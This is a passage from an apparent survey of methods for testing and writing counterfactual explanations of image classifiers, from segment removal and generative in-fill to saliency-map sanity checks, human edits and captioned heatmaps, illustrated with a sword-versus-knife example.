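Conversely, erasing a feature the network uses may not change the label if another feature acts as a backup. Suppose the network adds 2 points to the sword score if the drawing has a sword's tip, a guard or both, and the label changes if the score falls by more than 1.5 points. If the drawing has both, erasing the tip alone leaves the score unchanged because the guard is still there. Someone who tested only the tip would wrongly conclude that it was irrelevant.

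A backup can also make the segment search return more segments than necessary. Suppose that removing the blade lowers the score by 0.5 points. The search starts from the blade, because no other single removal has any effect. It then tries removing the blade with the tip and the blade with the guard, but neither changes the label. The score falls by 2.5 points only when it removes all three. The search would return the blade, tip and guard, although removing just the tip and guard would have changed the label.

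When Vermeire and Martens checked the results for 1,000 real photographs, 195 of the sets of segments that changed the label contained a smaller set that also changed it. These were 39% smaller on average. Vermeire and Martens consider the check optional, partly because it is slow (almost eight minutes for a set of 13 segments), but a writer who wants to name the features that mattered should probably run it.

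### What to put in the gap

An image has a value at every pixel, so removing a segment means replacing it with something. Black pixels are a common choice, but they change little in a picture that is already dark. Vermeire and Martens compared blurring the segment, filling it with its own average colour or the picture's, filling it with random values, and simple inpainting, which extends the surrounding pixels into the gap. The average colours and random values altered the pictures drastically, so Vermeire and Martens chose blurring as one of the milder options.

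Blurring a feature to remove it leaves an unusual patch in a sharp photograph. In one picture, blurring the body of a warplane changed the label to "hummingbird". The classifier had probably never been trained on a plane with a blurred body, so its answer may be due more to the blur than to the missing plane. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a general problem with removal tests. A lower score could mean that the classifier relied on the deleted feature, or only that the edited picture is unlike its training images. Some researchers retrain the classifier on edited pictures to address this, but the result then applies to a different classifier from the one that made the decision.

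In *Explaining image classifiers by counterfactual generation* (2018), Chang, Creager and colleagues instead filled the gap using a generative model, a network that produces images. The model draws something plausible given the rest of the picture, so the classifier receives an image closer to those it learned from.

Since several fillings may be plausible, one can average over them. If $m(r)$ is the margin when the gap contains $r$, the average is

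$$\bar m = \sum_r p(r \mid \text{rest of the picture})\; m(r)$$

Suppose we erase the tip of the invented sword, and the generator draws a sword's tip 80% of the time and a knife's tip 20%. The margins are 1.25 and −0.5 respectively, so the average is $0.8 \times 1.25 + 0.2 \times (-0.5) = 0.9$, compared with 0.25 when we blanked the tip. The tip seems to matter much less with in-fill because the generator usually puts it back.

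In-fill therefore tests the classifier with whatever usually goes with this blade, guard and handle. If the generator always drew a sword's tip, the test would show no effect, even if the classifier relied heavily on the tip. To test the sentence about the knife, someone has to tell the generator what to draw.

### Swapping regions between an image and its counterpart

Eckstein and colleagues generate a complete counterpart of the picture in the counter class, and then find out which part of the change mattered. They use this mainly to compare heatmaps:

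1. Translate the picture into the counter class with a cycle-GAN. A GAN is a generator that learns by competing with a second network, which tries to distinguish its images from real ones. A cycle-GAN learns to translate images between two classes.
2. Keep the result only if the classifier gives the counter class a probability of at least 0.8.
3. Take the area that scores highest on a heatmap, and paste it from the original into the counterpart, with blurred edges to hide the seams.
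4. Record how far this raises the probability of the original class. Repeat with larger and larger areas.

The score is the area under a curve that plots the probability gained against the size of the pasted region. It is close to 1 if pasting a tiny region restores the original label.

For the sword, the generator would redraw the whole picture as a knife, and the test would paste the sword's tip back in. If the classifier then answered "sword" again, the tip would be enough to outweigh the rest of the knife drawing. That wouldn't quite show that giving the sword a knife's tip would change the answer to "knife", because the rest of that drawing would still be a sword.

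Eckstein and colleagues used the test to compare ordinary heatmaps with new versions that take the counterpart as their reference instead of a blank picture. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up the gradients along a straight path from the reference to the picture. These are its results, next to those for a plain pixel-by-pixel difference between the two pictures and for a random map:

| Pictures | Blank reference | Counterpart as reference | Plain difference | Random map |
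|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Synapses | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Odd or even number of triangles | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Which of three shapes is missing | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

The last row is particularly relevant to the knife, because the correct label depends on a shape being absent. With a blank reference, the map did no better than a random one. If the reference is a counterpart that contains the missing shape, the method can mark that shape.

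The plain difference did just as well on three of the four sets. In simple pictures the generator apparently made few irrelevant changes, so comparing the two pictures was enough, and the same may be true of line drawings. It was less true of the synapses, which are electron microscope images from fruit fly brains. The classifier can identify which neurotransmitter a synapse releases but human experts can't, so nobody could judge those maps by how sensible they look.

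The comparison is slightly uneven because the new maps were made with access to the same counterparts that the test used for scoring. The method also needs a cycle-GAN for every pair of classes, which means 45 for ten digits and 499,500 for the thousand classes of ImageNet, and it discards every picture that the generator fails to translate.

### Generated counterfactual images

*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) presents StylEx, a generator designed to change one attribute at a time. It builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN whose images depend on a long list of numbers called style coordinates. Changing one coordinate often changes one visible attribute, such as the shape of the eyes.

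An ordinary StyleGAN2 knows nothing about the classifier. Lang and co-authors therefore trained the generator together with an encoder, which converts a real picture into the generator's numbers so that the generator can reproduce it. They added a penalty that grows with the difference between the classifier's outputs for the original and the reproduction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = D_{KL}\big[C(x') \,\|\, C(x)\big]$$

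Here $x$ is the picture, $x'$ is its reproduction, and $D_{KL}$ is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The generator can't reduce the penalty if it leaves out details the classifier uses.

After training, the system moves each coordinate up and down on many pictures and measures the average effect on the class score. It keeps the most effective coordinate, sets aside the pictures on which that coordinate had a large effect, and repeats the process with the rest. Lang and colleagues then checked how many of 1,000 pictures changed label when they altered up to ten of the chosen attributes:

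| Classifier | Generator trained with the classifier | Generator trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% |

Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten attributes was rarely enough to change the label, but changing forty did so for 94% of the pictures. For one diseased leaf, changing any one of three attributes had a small effect, but changing all three together changed the label.

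Edits like these also help people name the feature, because watching glasses appear and disappear leaves much less to guess than seeing a bright region around the eyes in a heatmap. Volunteers watched four short animations of a single attribute changing and described the most prominent change in one to four words. For the top attribute of the perceived-age classifier, every description included the word "glasses".

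More recent methods mostly replace GANs with diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. In the method of Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, a heatmap determines where the edit may take place:

1. Draw a heatmap for the original class with Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, and mark the area where it exceeds 0.5.
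2. Tune the image decoder so that everything outside this area comes back almost unchanged.
3. Add some noise inside the area and remove it again, with the name of the counter class as a text prompt.
4. Compute how the classifier's loss for the counter class would change with each part of the compressed image. Adjust only the marked area to reduce that loss, and repeat the last two steps.

On a ResNet-50, this switched the label between zebra and sorrel (a chestnut horse) in 98.5% of cases, and in every case for cheetah and cougar and for Egyptian and Persian cats. An earlier diffusion method, ACE, switched the label in 47% to 97% of cases, depending on the classes and settings. In one example, stripes and spots appeared on a cougar cub's face while the grass and rocks around it stayed the same.

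The high success rate supports the heatmap less than it seems to, because the method keeps adjusting the area for many rounds. An equally large area elsewhere might have worked too, so the comparison in the fourth step of the edit test is still necessary. A smaller area makes the task harder. When Luu and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the success rate on 100 pictures fell from 100% to 95%. The marked area can also leave out the place where a missing feature belongs, as it can in region swaps that start from a heatmap.

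*Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* (2026) presents a method that edits an autoencoder's compressed version of the picture and doesn't need a diffusion model. A first, unrestricted search moves this version towards the counter class for up to 25 steps, and the areas with the strongest gradients become the mask. A second search then changes only the masked area, for up to 500 steps.

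A changed label proves little by itself. In tests on 100 pictures of zebras and sorrels, masked edits changed the label for 99% of the pictures. Editing the pixels directly, with no mask or autoencoder, also changed it for 99%, but covered the pictures in artefacts. On a standard measure of distance from real images (lower is better), the direct edits scored 82.7 and the masked edits 48.6. Both kinds of edit would pass a test based only on the label, but the artefacts can't be described as a change to the stripes.

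### Changing a property by degrees

An edit test that compares only the original image with one edited version can miss effects in between. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2026) gives the example of a young person whose hair is changed from brown to grey to white. A classifier might predict an older age for grey hair but a young age for white hair, because bleached hair is fashionable among young people. Comparing only brown with white would then show no effect.

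They make the changes with a diffusion model that edits pictures according to written instructions. At each step the model predicts the noise $e$ in the picture $z$ twice, once with the instruction $c$ and once without it, and combines the two:

$$\bar e = e(z, \varnothing) + s\,\big(e(z, c) - e(z, \varnothing)\big)$$

Raising $s$ makes the edit follow the instruction more closely, so a series of values produces a series of pictures with, say, darker and darker fur. If $F(x_k)$ is the classifier's output at stage $k$ of $n$, the effect of the property is the average steepness of the curve:

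$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left|\frac{dF}{dx}(x_k)\right|$$

A value of 0.01 means the output moves by about one percentage point per stage. Random fluctuations also produce steepness, so Penzel and Denzler shuffle the order of the outputs 10,000 times and check whether the real order gives an unusually high value.

For their main test, they trained three classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs: one on ordinary pictures, one only on dark cats and light dogs, and one only on light cats and dark dogs. They then darkened a light dog's fur and, separately, the background as a control.

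| Classifier | Effect of fur colour | Effect of background | Label changed with fur colour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 0.0099 | 0.00060 | No |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | 0.00006 | Yes |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | 0.00013 | Yes |

Fur colour had a far larger effect than the background in all three classifiers. Every effect of the background was also statistically significant, so significance doesn't show that a property mattered much. The ordinary classifier's score for fur colour was nearly as high as the others', although its answer never changed from "dog", so for this picture only the labels clearly distinguish the biased classifiers. The averages over all the pictures of dark cats separate the classifiers better, at 0.0015 for the ordinary one and 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased ones.

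Penzel and Denzler also used the score to predict whether changing the fur colour would change a classifier's output. Their predictions were right 84.3% and 82.2% of the time for the two biased classifiers, while the best of six heatmap methods reached 67.7% and 67.1%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because their score is calculated from the classifier's outputs during that same edit, while the heatmap predictions used how much the map changed.

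A graded edit would straighten one edge of the sword's tip a little at a time. This would show how straight the edge has to be before the label becomes "knife". The counterfactual statement could then give an angle or a curvature instead of a vague word like "straight".

The result would apply only to the version of the network that was tested. When Penzel and Denzler followed several networks through training, the effect of grey hair on perceived age rose and fell sharply between rounds, even late in training. One network, a DenseNet, labelled the original photograph correctly after every round, but greying the hair changed its answer after only some of them.

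### What else did the edit change?

An edit can change more than the feature it is named for. Straightening one edge of the sword's tip narrows the blade, but it may also move the point to one side and reduce the amount of ink. If the label then becomes "knife", any of these changes could be the reason. The volunteers who agreed on "glasses" described the most prominent change, but a less prominent one, perhaps in the skin around the eyes, could have contributed to the classifier's new label.

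Penzel and Denzler recommend inspecting the edited pictures, which helps but catches only the changes a person can see. Another check is to make only the unintended change. If narrowing the blade without straightening it leaves the label at "sword", the width is unlikely to be the explanation. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals* includes an optional penalty on the number of traits that change. With the penalty, the edits changed fewer traits in three of four tests on photographs of faces, the exception being changes to apparent age in the higher-resolution of the two sets of photographs.

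Some properties can be changed without a generator. Penzel and Denzler tested classifiers that tell melanomas from harmless moles. They had trained some of them on data in which half of the moles had a colourful patch, such as a sticking plaster, next to them. They then blended such patches into photographs of melanomas, from transparent to fully visible. The effect on a ResNet-18 was 0.00531 with biased training and 0.00061 with unbiased training, and the biased network switched from "melanoma" to "mole". This result is easy to interpret because the edit and the named property are almost the same thing. In another test, they photographed toy animals on a turntable to see whether the viewing angle affected a network's answer.

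A generator's edits can reflect its own training as well as the classifier's decision. Luu and colleagues prompt a diffusion model with the name of the counter class. The model learned from captioned pictures what a Persian cat usually looks like, and can add long fluffy fur for that reason alone. The classifier might have responded to a less visible change in the same area, in which case a reader would wrongly conclude that the fur changed the label. Luu and colleagues raise this worry about methods that rely on a second, more robust classifier, since the extra network can obscure what the original one contributed. It also applies to their own diffusion model, although the original classifier does steer the edit.

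In the sword example, a generator trained mostly on kitchen knives might draw a broad blade, a plain handle and the corner together. The corner would be easy to notice and describe, even if the classifier had responded to the breadth of the blade.

A generator can also leave out what the classifier relies on. When Lang and colleagues trained their generator without the classifier, every retina it produced looked healthy, and no labels changed. The generator had never learned to produce the signs of disease, so the unchanged labels don't show that the attributes were irrelevant.

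A generated knife could be checked by adapting the region swaps of Eckstein and colleagues. Starting from the finished picture, one feature of the sword is restored at a time, first its tip, then the width of its blade, then its handle. If restoring the tip changes the classifier's decision back to "sword" and restoring the others doesn't, the tip was necessary for the change. The same test can be applied within the tip by curving its straight edge again and leaving everything else as the generator drew it.

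## How reliable are explanations that people write from heatmaps?

An edit test can check an explanation, but someone has to write it first. A person working from a heatmap has to pick one property of a bright region, and what they already know about swords and knives will probably influence their choice. A large set of classes also requires a very large number of written explanations.

### Curved edges, or something else about the tip?

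A heatmap that is bright at the sword's tip doesn't show whether the tip's curvature, angle, line thickness or position mattered, so two people could attribute the classifier's decision to different properties.

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, propose changing one property at a time and measuring the effect. They worked with ProtoPNet, a prototype network that learned ten reference patches for each of 200 bird species. If $g$ is the similarity between a picture and a prototype, and $\hat g_i$ is the similarity after changing property $i$, the importance of that property is

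$$\phi_i = g - \hat g_i$$

A large positive value means that the change weakened the match. Nauta and colleagues automated changes to five properties. They shifted every colour to its opposite to test hue, and blended the picture with grey to reduce saturation or contrast. They removed texture with a filter that smooths out fine detail. They distorted shape by cutting the picture into 25 horizontal stripes and moving the upper part of each stripe sideways by 5 to 10 pixels.

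One prototype shows a patch of green plumage from a Spotted Catbird. Texture, contrast and saturation mattered for this prototype but hue was unimportant, although a person would expect it to match other green birds. The explanation "because of the green feathers" would therefore have identified the right part of the image but the wrong property. When Nauta and colleagues looked at birds of other species that closely matched the prototype, they found high-contrast dots, many of them not green.

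The scores that describe a prototype in general are harder to interpret. Nauta and colleagues average $\phi_i$ over all 5,994 training pictures and count a property as important if the average is above zero. Only about 30 of those pictures show the prototype's own species. For each of the five properties, the median of these averages across prototypes was close to zero, so roughly half of the prototypes pass the threshold, some only just. Slightly positive scores are uninformative, unlike high ones such as those for the catbird's dots.

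For the sword, these five changes would hardly narrow the choice. Changing the hue or saturation of black lines on white paper does nothing, and there is little texture to smooth. The answer would nearly always be "shape", which covers both curvature and angle. Nauta and colleagues deliberately left out angle, size and position because they considered networks like theirs insensitive to them. Somebody explaining a sword would want to test that assumption.

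The method carries over easily if we choose better changes. Suppose that straightening the edges of the tip lowers its sword score from 5 to 2, and thinning the lines lowers it from 5 to 4. Curvature then has an importance of 3 and thickness an importance of 1, so "curved edges" is the better name. But if straightening the edges also lowers the tip's knife score from 1 to −2, the margin between sword and knife stays at 4. Curvature would then help explain why the network labelled the drawing a sword, but not why it scored sword higher than knife.

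### A heatmap from an untrained network

A writer could also name a property that the classifier never used, because the heatmap looks convincing for some other reason. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made this point by comparing heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no classifier or training, so its output can't explain a classification. Yet the output looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps and often marked features that a person would expect to matter.

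The closest resemblance was to Guided Backprop, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM combines this pixel-level map with Grad-CAM.

Adebayo and colleagues ran two tests of whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned. In the first, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, working from the output back to the input, and redrew the map at each stage. In the second, they trained a new network on the same pictures with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training pictures but does no better than guessing on new ones. If the map for a drawing looks the same as the original network's map in either test, it can't be showing what the network learned about swords.

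Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even after every weight in the network had been randomised.

With input × gradient and integrated gradients, the outline of a junco, a small bird, remained visible in the heatmaps after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many of the classifier's layers. But the signs of the values had changed, and when signs were included, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. Someone looking at the heatmaps without signs would have seen much the same bird and might have written much the same explanation.

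The problem is worse for line drawings, because input × gradient marks only the ink if the software stores blank paper as zero. Given a drawing of a sword, even random gradients would then produce a speckled picture of the sword. Adebayo and colleagues found that this effect was especially strong for handwritten digits. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reproduces their maps of a handwritten 0 and notes that most methods gave very similar maps for a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels.

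Plain gradients can also trace lines. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a tiny network that slides one filter, three pixels wide, across the picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. If $w_{kl}$ are the filter's weights, and $a_{ij}$ is 1 where the filter's result is at least zero and 0 elsewhere, the gradient at a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

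Where the paper is blank, the pattern of ones and zeros is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. The gradient can change only near a line, so the map will show where the lines are even if the filter's weights are random.

This also matters for a localised heatmap of the sword. Two edges meet at the tip, so the ink is denser there than in the middle of the blade. A slightly blurred map might be brighter at the tip for that reason alone. A writer who already thinks the tip distinguishes a sword from a knife would have little reason to doubt the map.

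### Do the randomisation tests work?

Later work has weakened the case for ranking heatmap methods by these tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A trained network's heatmap should highlight the digit, and an untrained network's may well do so too, since there is nothing else to respond to. Both heatmaps would then be correct, and the test would wrongly fail the method because they are similar.

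They designed tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some of the digits, then trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the added shape. Both reached 99% accuracy. Guided Backprop highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second, and neither map looked like the one for an untrained network. Guided Backprop also did well on pairs of photographs where only one photograph determined the label. Its maps therefore depend at least partly on the network, although Adebayo's tests made them look independent of it.

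The same objection applies to most drawings. If the sword is alone on the page, similar maps from a trained and an untrained network don't prove that the method is useless, but they give us no reason to trust the map either. Adding an irrelevant circle next to the sword, as Yona and Greenfeld did with digits, would show whether the method can distinguish the sword from the circle, but not whether it can distinguish the sword's tip from its guard.

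A different criticism concerns how the tests measure similarity. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examine a common measure called structural similarity. For two maps $A$ and $B$, one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ measures how far the two maps vary together, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each varies, and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are random noise, $\sigma_{AB}$ is about zero and the similarity is very low. Pure noise therefore passes the test with an excellent score. Gradients of deep networks are often noisy, which may be part of the reason they did so well.

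Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backprop clearly outperformed plain gradients, input × gradient and integrated gradients when they blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured the effect on the network's output. They argue that randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to blank paper, randomising the layers above them can't make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should stay dark there. In a ResNet-34, the signal can also bypass a randomised layer, and the class scores before and after randomisation remained clearly correlated.

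Researchers still use the tests, but more carefully. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises all the main layers and leaves out structural similarity because of this criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as one diagnostic among several. One of the methods it examines gave nearly identical maps after the weights of the last three layers were randomised, with similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures. By Binder's argument, some of that similarity is expected.

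The choice of measure can even reverse the result. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), maps of one kind made before and after randomisation had a similarity of 0.963 on a measure that compares all the values together. But the highest-scoring tenths of those maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the roughly 0.10 expected by chance. The second figure matters more for written explanations, because people write about the bright parts.

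*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient. They are clearly not sufficient, but "necessary" is a bit strong, because a good method could fail them when only some of the layers are random or the picture contains a single object. The tests also assess the method that produced the heatmap, not the explanation someone writes from it. Writers could be tested in a similar way by mixing in some heatmaps from an untrained network without telling them which. If they write "because of the curved edges at its tip" just as readily from those, the heatmaps are contributing very little to the explanations.

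### How people correct a misclassified image

People's knowledge of the classes may influence the counterfactual half of the explanation even more. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) showed computer science students images that a network had mislabelled and asked them to edit each one with a simple drawing tool so that the network would label it correctly. The students saw both the correct label and the network's label, such as a 5 labelled as a 3, but no heatmap.

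In the main study, 42 students each edited 50 handwritten digits. A pilot with five students used 30 drawings from QuickDraw, a collection of doodles that people had 20 seconds to draw. The network in the pilot had only five classes: bicycle, giraffe, helicopter, mushroom and pizza.

Delaney and his co-authors then ran four automatic methods on the same images. Min-Edit, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed, searches for the smallest edit that changes the label. CEM-PN is Dhurandhar and colleagues' search for pertinent negatives. VLK also pulls the image towards typical examples of the correct class. Revise searches among images that a generative model can produce.

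The network labelled a drawing of a helicopter as a mushroom. People added rotor blades to the drawing, while three of the methods changed a few pixels so slightly that a viewer could hardly see the difference, and Revise found no answer. The network also labelled a drawing of an unfinished pizza as a mushroom, and people completed the pizza.

| Source of the edit | Network's confidence in the intended class, digits | Same, drawings | Value as training examples, digits | Same, drawings |
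|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 0.34 | 42.7% | 41.3% |
| CEM-PN | 0.59 | 0.19 | 43.2% | 41.5% |
| VLK | 0.66 | 0.31 | 49.3% | 45.9% |
| Revise | 0.33 | 0.16 | 45.8% | 49.4% |
| People | 0.94 | 0.71 | 50.1% | 56.0% |

(The confidence figures are averages over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off. For the last two columns, Delaney and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the edited images and compared its accuracy with that of one trained on well-chosen examples.)

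People's edits made the network much more confident in the intended class, and were significantly larger than the edits from Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK. Half of the students working on digits were told to make the smallest changes possible. They did change less, but their edits were still larger than those from the three methods. On digits, Revise's changes were about as large as people's on one distance measure and larger on another.

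People's digits were only slightly better training examples than VLK's, and Revise did considerably better than people on one measure of how unusual an image is.

The comparison used the average of everyone's edits to each image, and this affects the two main findings differently. If $I$ is the original image and $I'_k$ is the version edited by person $k$ out of $n$, then for either of the distances in the study

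$$\Big\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_k I'_k - I\Big\| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \big\|I'_k - I\big\|$$

The averaged image can't be further from the original than the individual edits are on average, so averaging can't have created the finding that people make large edits, and probably understates it. But averaging also removes individual quirks, so it may have made people's images look more typical of the correct class than most of them were.

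The instructions may also have had an effect. Somebody trying to "help the program" will naturally draw a clear 5, even if they could have explained the mistake with a smaller change. Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious about explanations such as "it is not a knife because no straight edge meets a curved one". People asked to turn a sword into a knife would probably draw a typical knife, with the broad blade and plain handle as well as the corner. The explanation probably comes from the same idea of a typical knife, and may have little to do with what this network would need to classify the image as a knife.

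### Would two people write the same sentence?

If the heatmap determined the explanation, two people looking at it independently should write roughly the same thing. None of these four studies gives a rate of agreement between explanations written from the same heatmap. Delaney's experiment reports averages rather than how far the students agreed, and the students had no heatmap. The volunteers who all mentioned glasses in *Explaining in Style* were watching an animation in which the glasses appeared and disappeared. *HIVE* asked people to choose a class, and the user study by Theodorus and his co-authors was about how interpretable people found BagNet.

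Agreement between writers would be fairly easy to measure. Two people would write explanations for the same hundred heatmaps, and a third would record whether each pair of explanations named the same region and the same property. I would guess that the writers would agree much more often on the region than on the property, since the map marks the region.

Agreement between two people wouldn't make their explanations faithful to the network. If they had learned about knives from similar examples, both could mention the corner and both be wrong about what the network used. Disagreement would be more informative. If one writes "curved edges" and the other writes "sharp point", at least one of them has left something out or named the wrong property.

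### 62,250 pairs of classes

Writing explanations by hand also takes time. With 250 classes, there are $250 \times 249 = 62{,}250$ ordered pairs of predicted class and counter class. The order matters because "sword rather than knife" and "knife rather than sword" concern different drawings and may need different features. QuickDraw has 345 classes, and so 118,680 pairs, and its 50 million drawings add to the work.

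The sessions with QuickDraw drawings give a rough idea of the time involved. They took about 15 minutes for 30 drawings, or 30 seconds each, including the instructions. A careful sentence might well take longer than an edit, but at 30 seconds each, the totals for an invented collection of 20,000 drawings in 250 classes would be:

| Explanations written | Number | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| One for each ordered pair of classes | 62,250 | 519 |
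| One for each drawing against each of five close rivals | 100,000 | 833 |
| One for each drawing against every other class | 4,980,000 | 41,500 |

The first row is about 13 weeks of full-time work for one person, which is tedious but possible. The last is about 20 years.

The number of class pairs is therefore a weaker objection than it seems, because comparing only close rivals removes nearly all of the work. Nobody needs an explanation of how the classifier separates unrelated classes, such as swords and giraffes, and Prabhushankar and colleagues found that most contrastive maps for one photograph were the same.

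Writing one sentence per pair, as in the first row, takes less work but has a different problem. The sentence describes swords and knives in general, and may not fit a particular drawing. If a drawing shows the sword in its scabbard, with the tip hidden, "because of the curved edges at its tip" can't be the reason for the label. Each drawing therefore needs its own explanation, which brings back the larger totals. Those totals don't include the edit tests, each of which needs several new drawings.

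Automatic measurements can replace the work of writing explanations with the work of reading scores. The method of Nauta and colleagues produces 10,000 importance scores for every picture, five for each of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes, and someone still has to decide which ones to include in a written explanation.

### Why keep people involved?

In *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021) agree that heatmaps encourage people to see what they expect. To address this, they argue for giving people a more active role. Their tool lets a person edit a picture and see the classifier's new score at once, so that the person can form a hypothesis, test it with an edit and revise it.

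The tool uses StyleGAN2 to mix features from several pictures. A user might take the hair from one face and the skin tone from another while trying to keep the expression the same.

Kirchler and colleagues' main example is a network that detects smiles. Four heatmap methods mostly highlighted the area around the mouth, as expected. But closing an open mouth barely lowered the smile score for two of the faces. For one face with an uncertain score, darkening the skin and hair led to a confident "not smiling", and increasing the make-up led to a confident "smiling". The researchers suggest the training photographs may be responsible, since female celebrities at public events are more likely both to wear make-up and to smile.

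Adding a slight smile to another face changed its label, so the mouth did matter in some cases. The explanation "because of the mouth" is therefore partly right but incomplete, and the heatmaps did not show what was missing. A heatmap can mark a cheek, but it cannot show that the cheek's colour affected the label.

A person can also notice when an edit has gone wrong. When Kirchler and colleagues changed make-up automatically, face shape and facial hair changed too. A person who sees this can reject the edit and try again, while an automatic procedure might record the result as an effect of make-up.

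Trying many edits can also improve the wording of an explanation. Kirchler and colleagues edited images for a network that distinguished black-eyed Susans from sunflowers. Making a flower's centre darker and slightly smaller, with almost no change to the petals, changed the network's classification to black-eyed Susan. Other edits showed that a large centre alone wasn't enough for "black-eyed Susan", nor was a small centre alone enough for "sunflower". They conclude that the network's decisions are too complex for a simple rule, such as larger petals making one class more likely.

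The evidence for the tool comes from its designers' case studies on a handful of faces and flowers, not from a trial with users. Some effects varied between faces. Make-up had the opposite effect on one face, and darker skin made no difference to some others. In the picture with darker skin and hair, the eyes had also become larger, which may have affected the score. The approach also needs a good image generator, which usually requires several thousand training pictures.

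Kirchler and colleagues concede that confirmation bias may persist even with an interactive tool, because the user chooses which edits to try. A user convinced that curved edges raise the sword score could keep drawing swords with more curved tips and see the score rise. They would learn more by writing down a prediction and then trying the drawings most likely to prove it wrong, such as a sword with a straight-sided tip and a knife with a curved one.

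## Can a trained network write the explanations?

Networks have been able to write fluent sentences about pictures for years, so getting one to write about swords and knives isn't difficult. Making the sentences depend on the classifier is harder. A network given only the drawing and the word "knife" could write a sensible explanation, but it would write the same one for every classifier that chose "sword".

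### Describing what is absent

Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language*, built a system for sentences much like the one about the missing corner. Its input is a photograph of a bird and the name of a counter class. A typical output is "This is not a Scarlet Tanager because it does not have black wings." The system works in three steps:

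1. An earlier network, which explains bird photographs in words, describes pictures of the counter class. Software extracts noun phrases such as "black wings" from these descriptions.
2. An evidence checker scores how well each phrase fits the new photograph, and the system keeps the phrase with the lowest score.
3. Fixed rules turn the phrase into a negative and add the opening "This is not a ... because".

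The training data were photographs with human-written descriptions of what is in them. Nobody had collected sentences about what is not in them, which would have been a much larger job because each bird would need an explanation for every species it does not belong to. Hendricks and colleagues therefore created negative examples by flipping attributes. If somebody wrote that a bird has a red eye, the checker learned that "black eye" does not fit the picture. This works when one attribute excludes the other. It would work less well for the sword, because a tip with a curved edge can also have a straight one.

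They tested the system by counting how often the supposedly absent phrase appeared in people's descriptions of the same photograph. It appeared 16.3% of the time when the phrase was a random candidate, and 7.4% when the better of two checkers chose it. The real error rate may be higher, since people don't mention everything they see. A separate program that guesses the species from a sentence was 54.4% accurate on ordinary explanations. Its accuracy fell to 36.6% when they added the checker's phrase as if the bird had that feature, and to 39.5% with a random candidate, so most of the drop came from the list of candidates, not the checker.

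Both measures leave out the image classifier's decision. Hendricks and colleagues state that the text is not meant to reflect the network's internal reasoning. They considered changing a bird's wing colour and watching the output, but judged such edits too difficult on natural photographs. The sentences can still help a reader tell similar birds apart. An ordinary explanation of a blue-winged warbler, "a yellow bird with a black wing and a black pointy beak", fits a common yellowthroat equally well. Mentioning that the warbler has no black face separates the two. But the black face is a fact about birds that the classifier might not use, so adding one to the image might not change the label, as adding a pertinent negative would.

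### Captions for heatmaps

A heatmap at least comes from the classifier, so a system that describes heatmaps has some connection to the decision. Captioning networks usually learn from pictures paired with text, but Tursun, Denman and colleagues (2023) knew of no dataset that paired heatmaps with text when they wrote *Towards Self-Explainability of Deep Neural Networks with Heatmap Captioning and Large-Language Models*. Creating such pairs is also difficult, because the bright areas have irregular shapes and a caption has to account for both the heatmap and the picture.

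They used a template instead, which needs no training on such pairs. Software draws a box around each connected bright area and fills in four attributes:

- **Identity.** CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, chooses the best label from COCO, a standard collection of photographs.
- **Position and size.** The caption gives the object's place in a grid of nine and its share of the picture.
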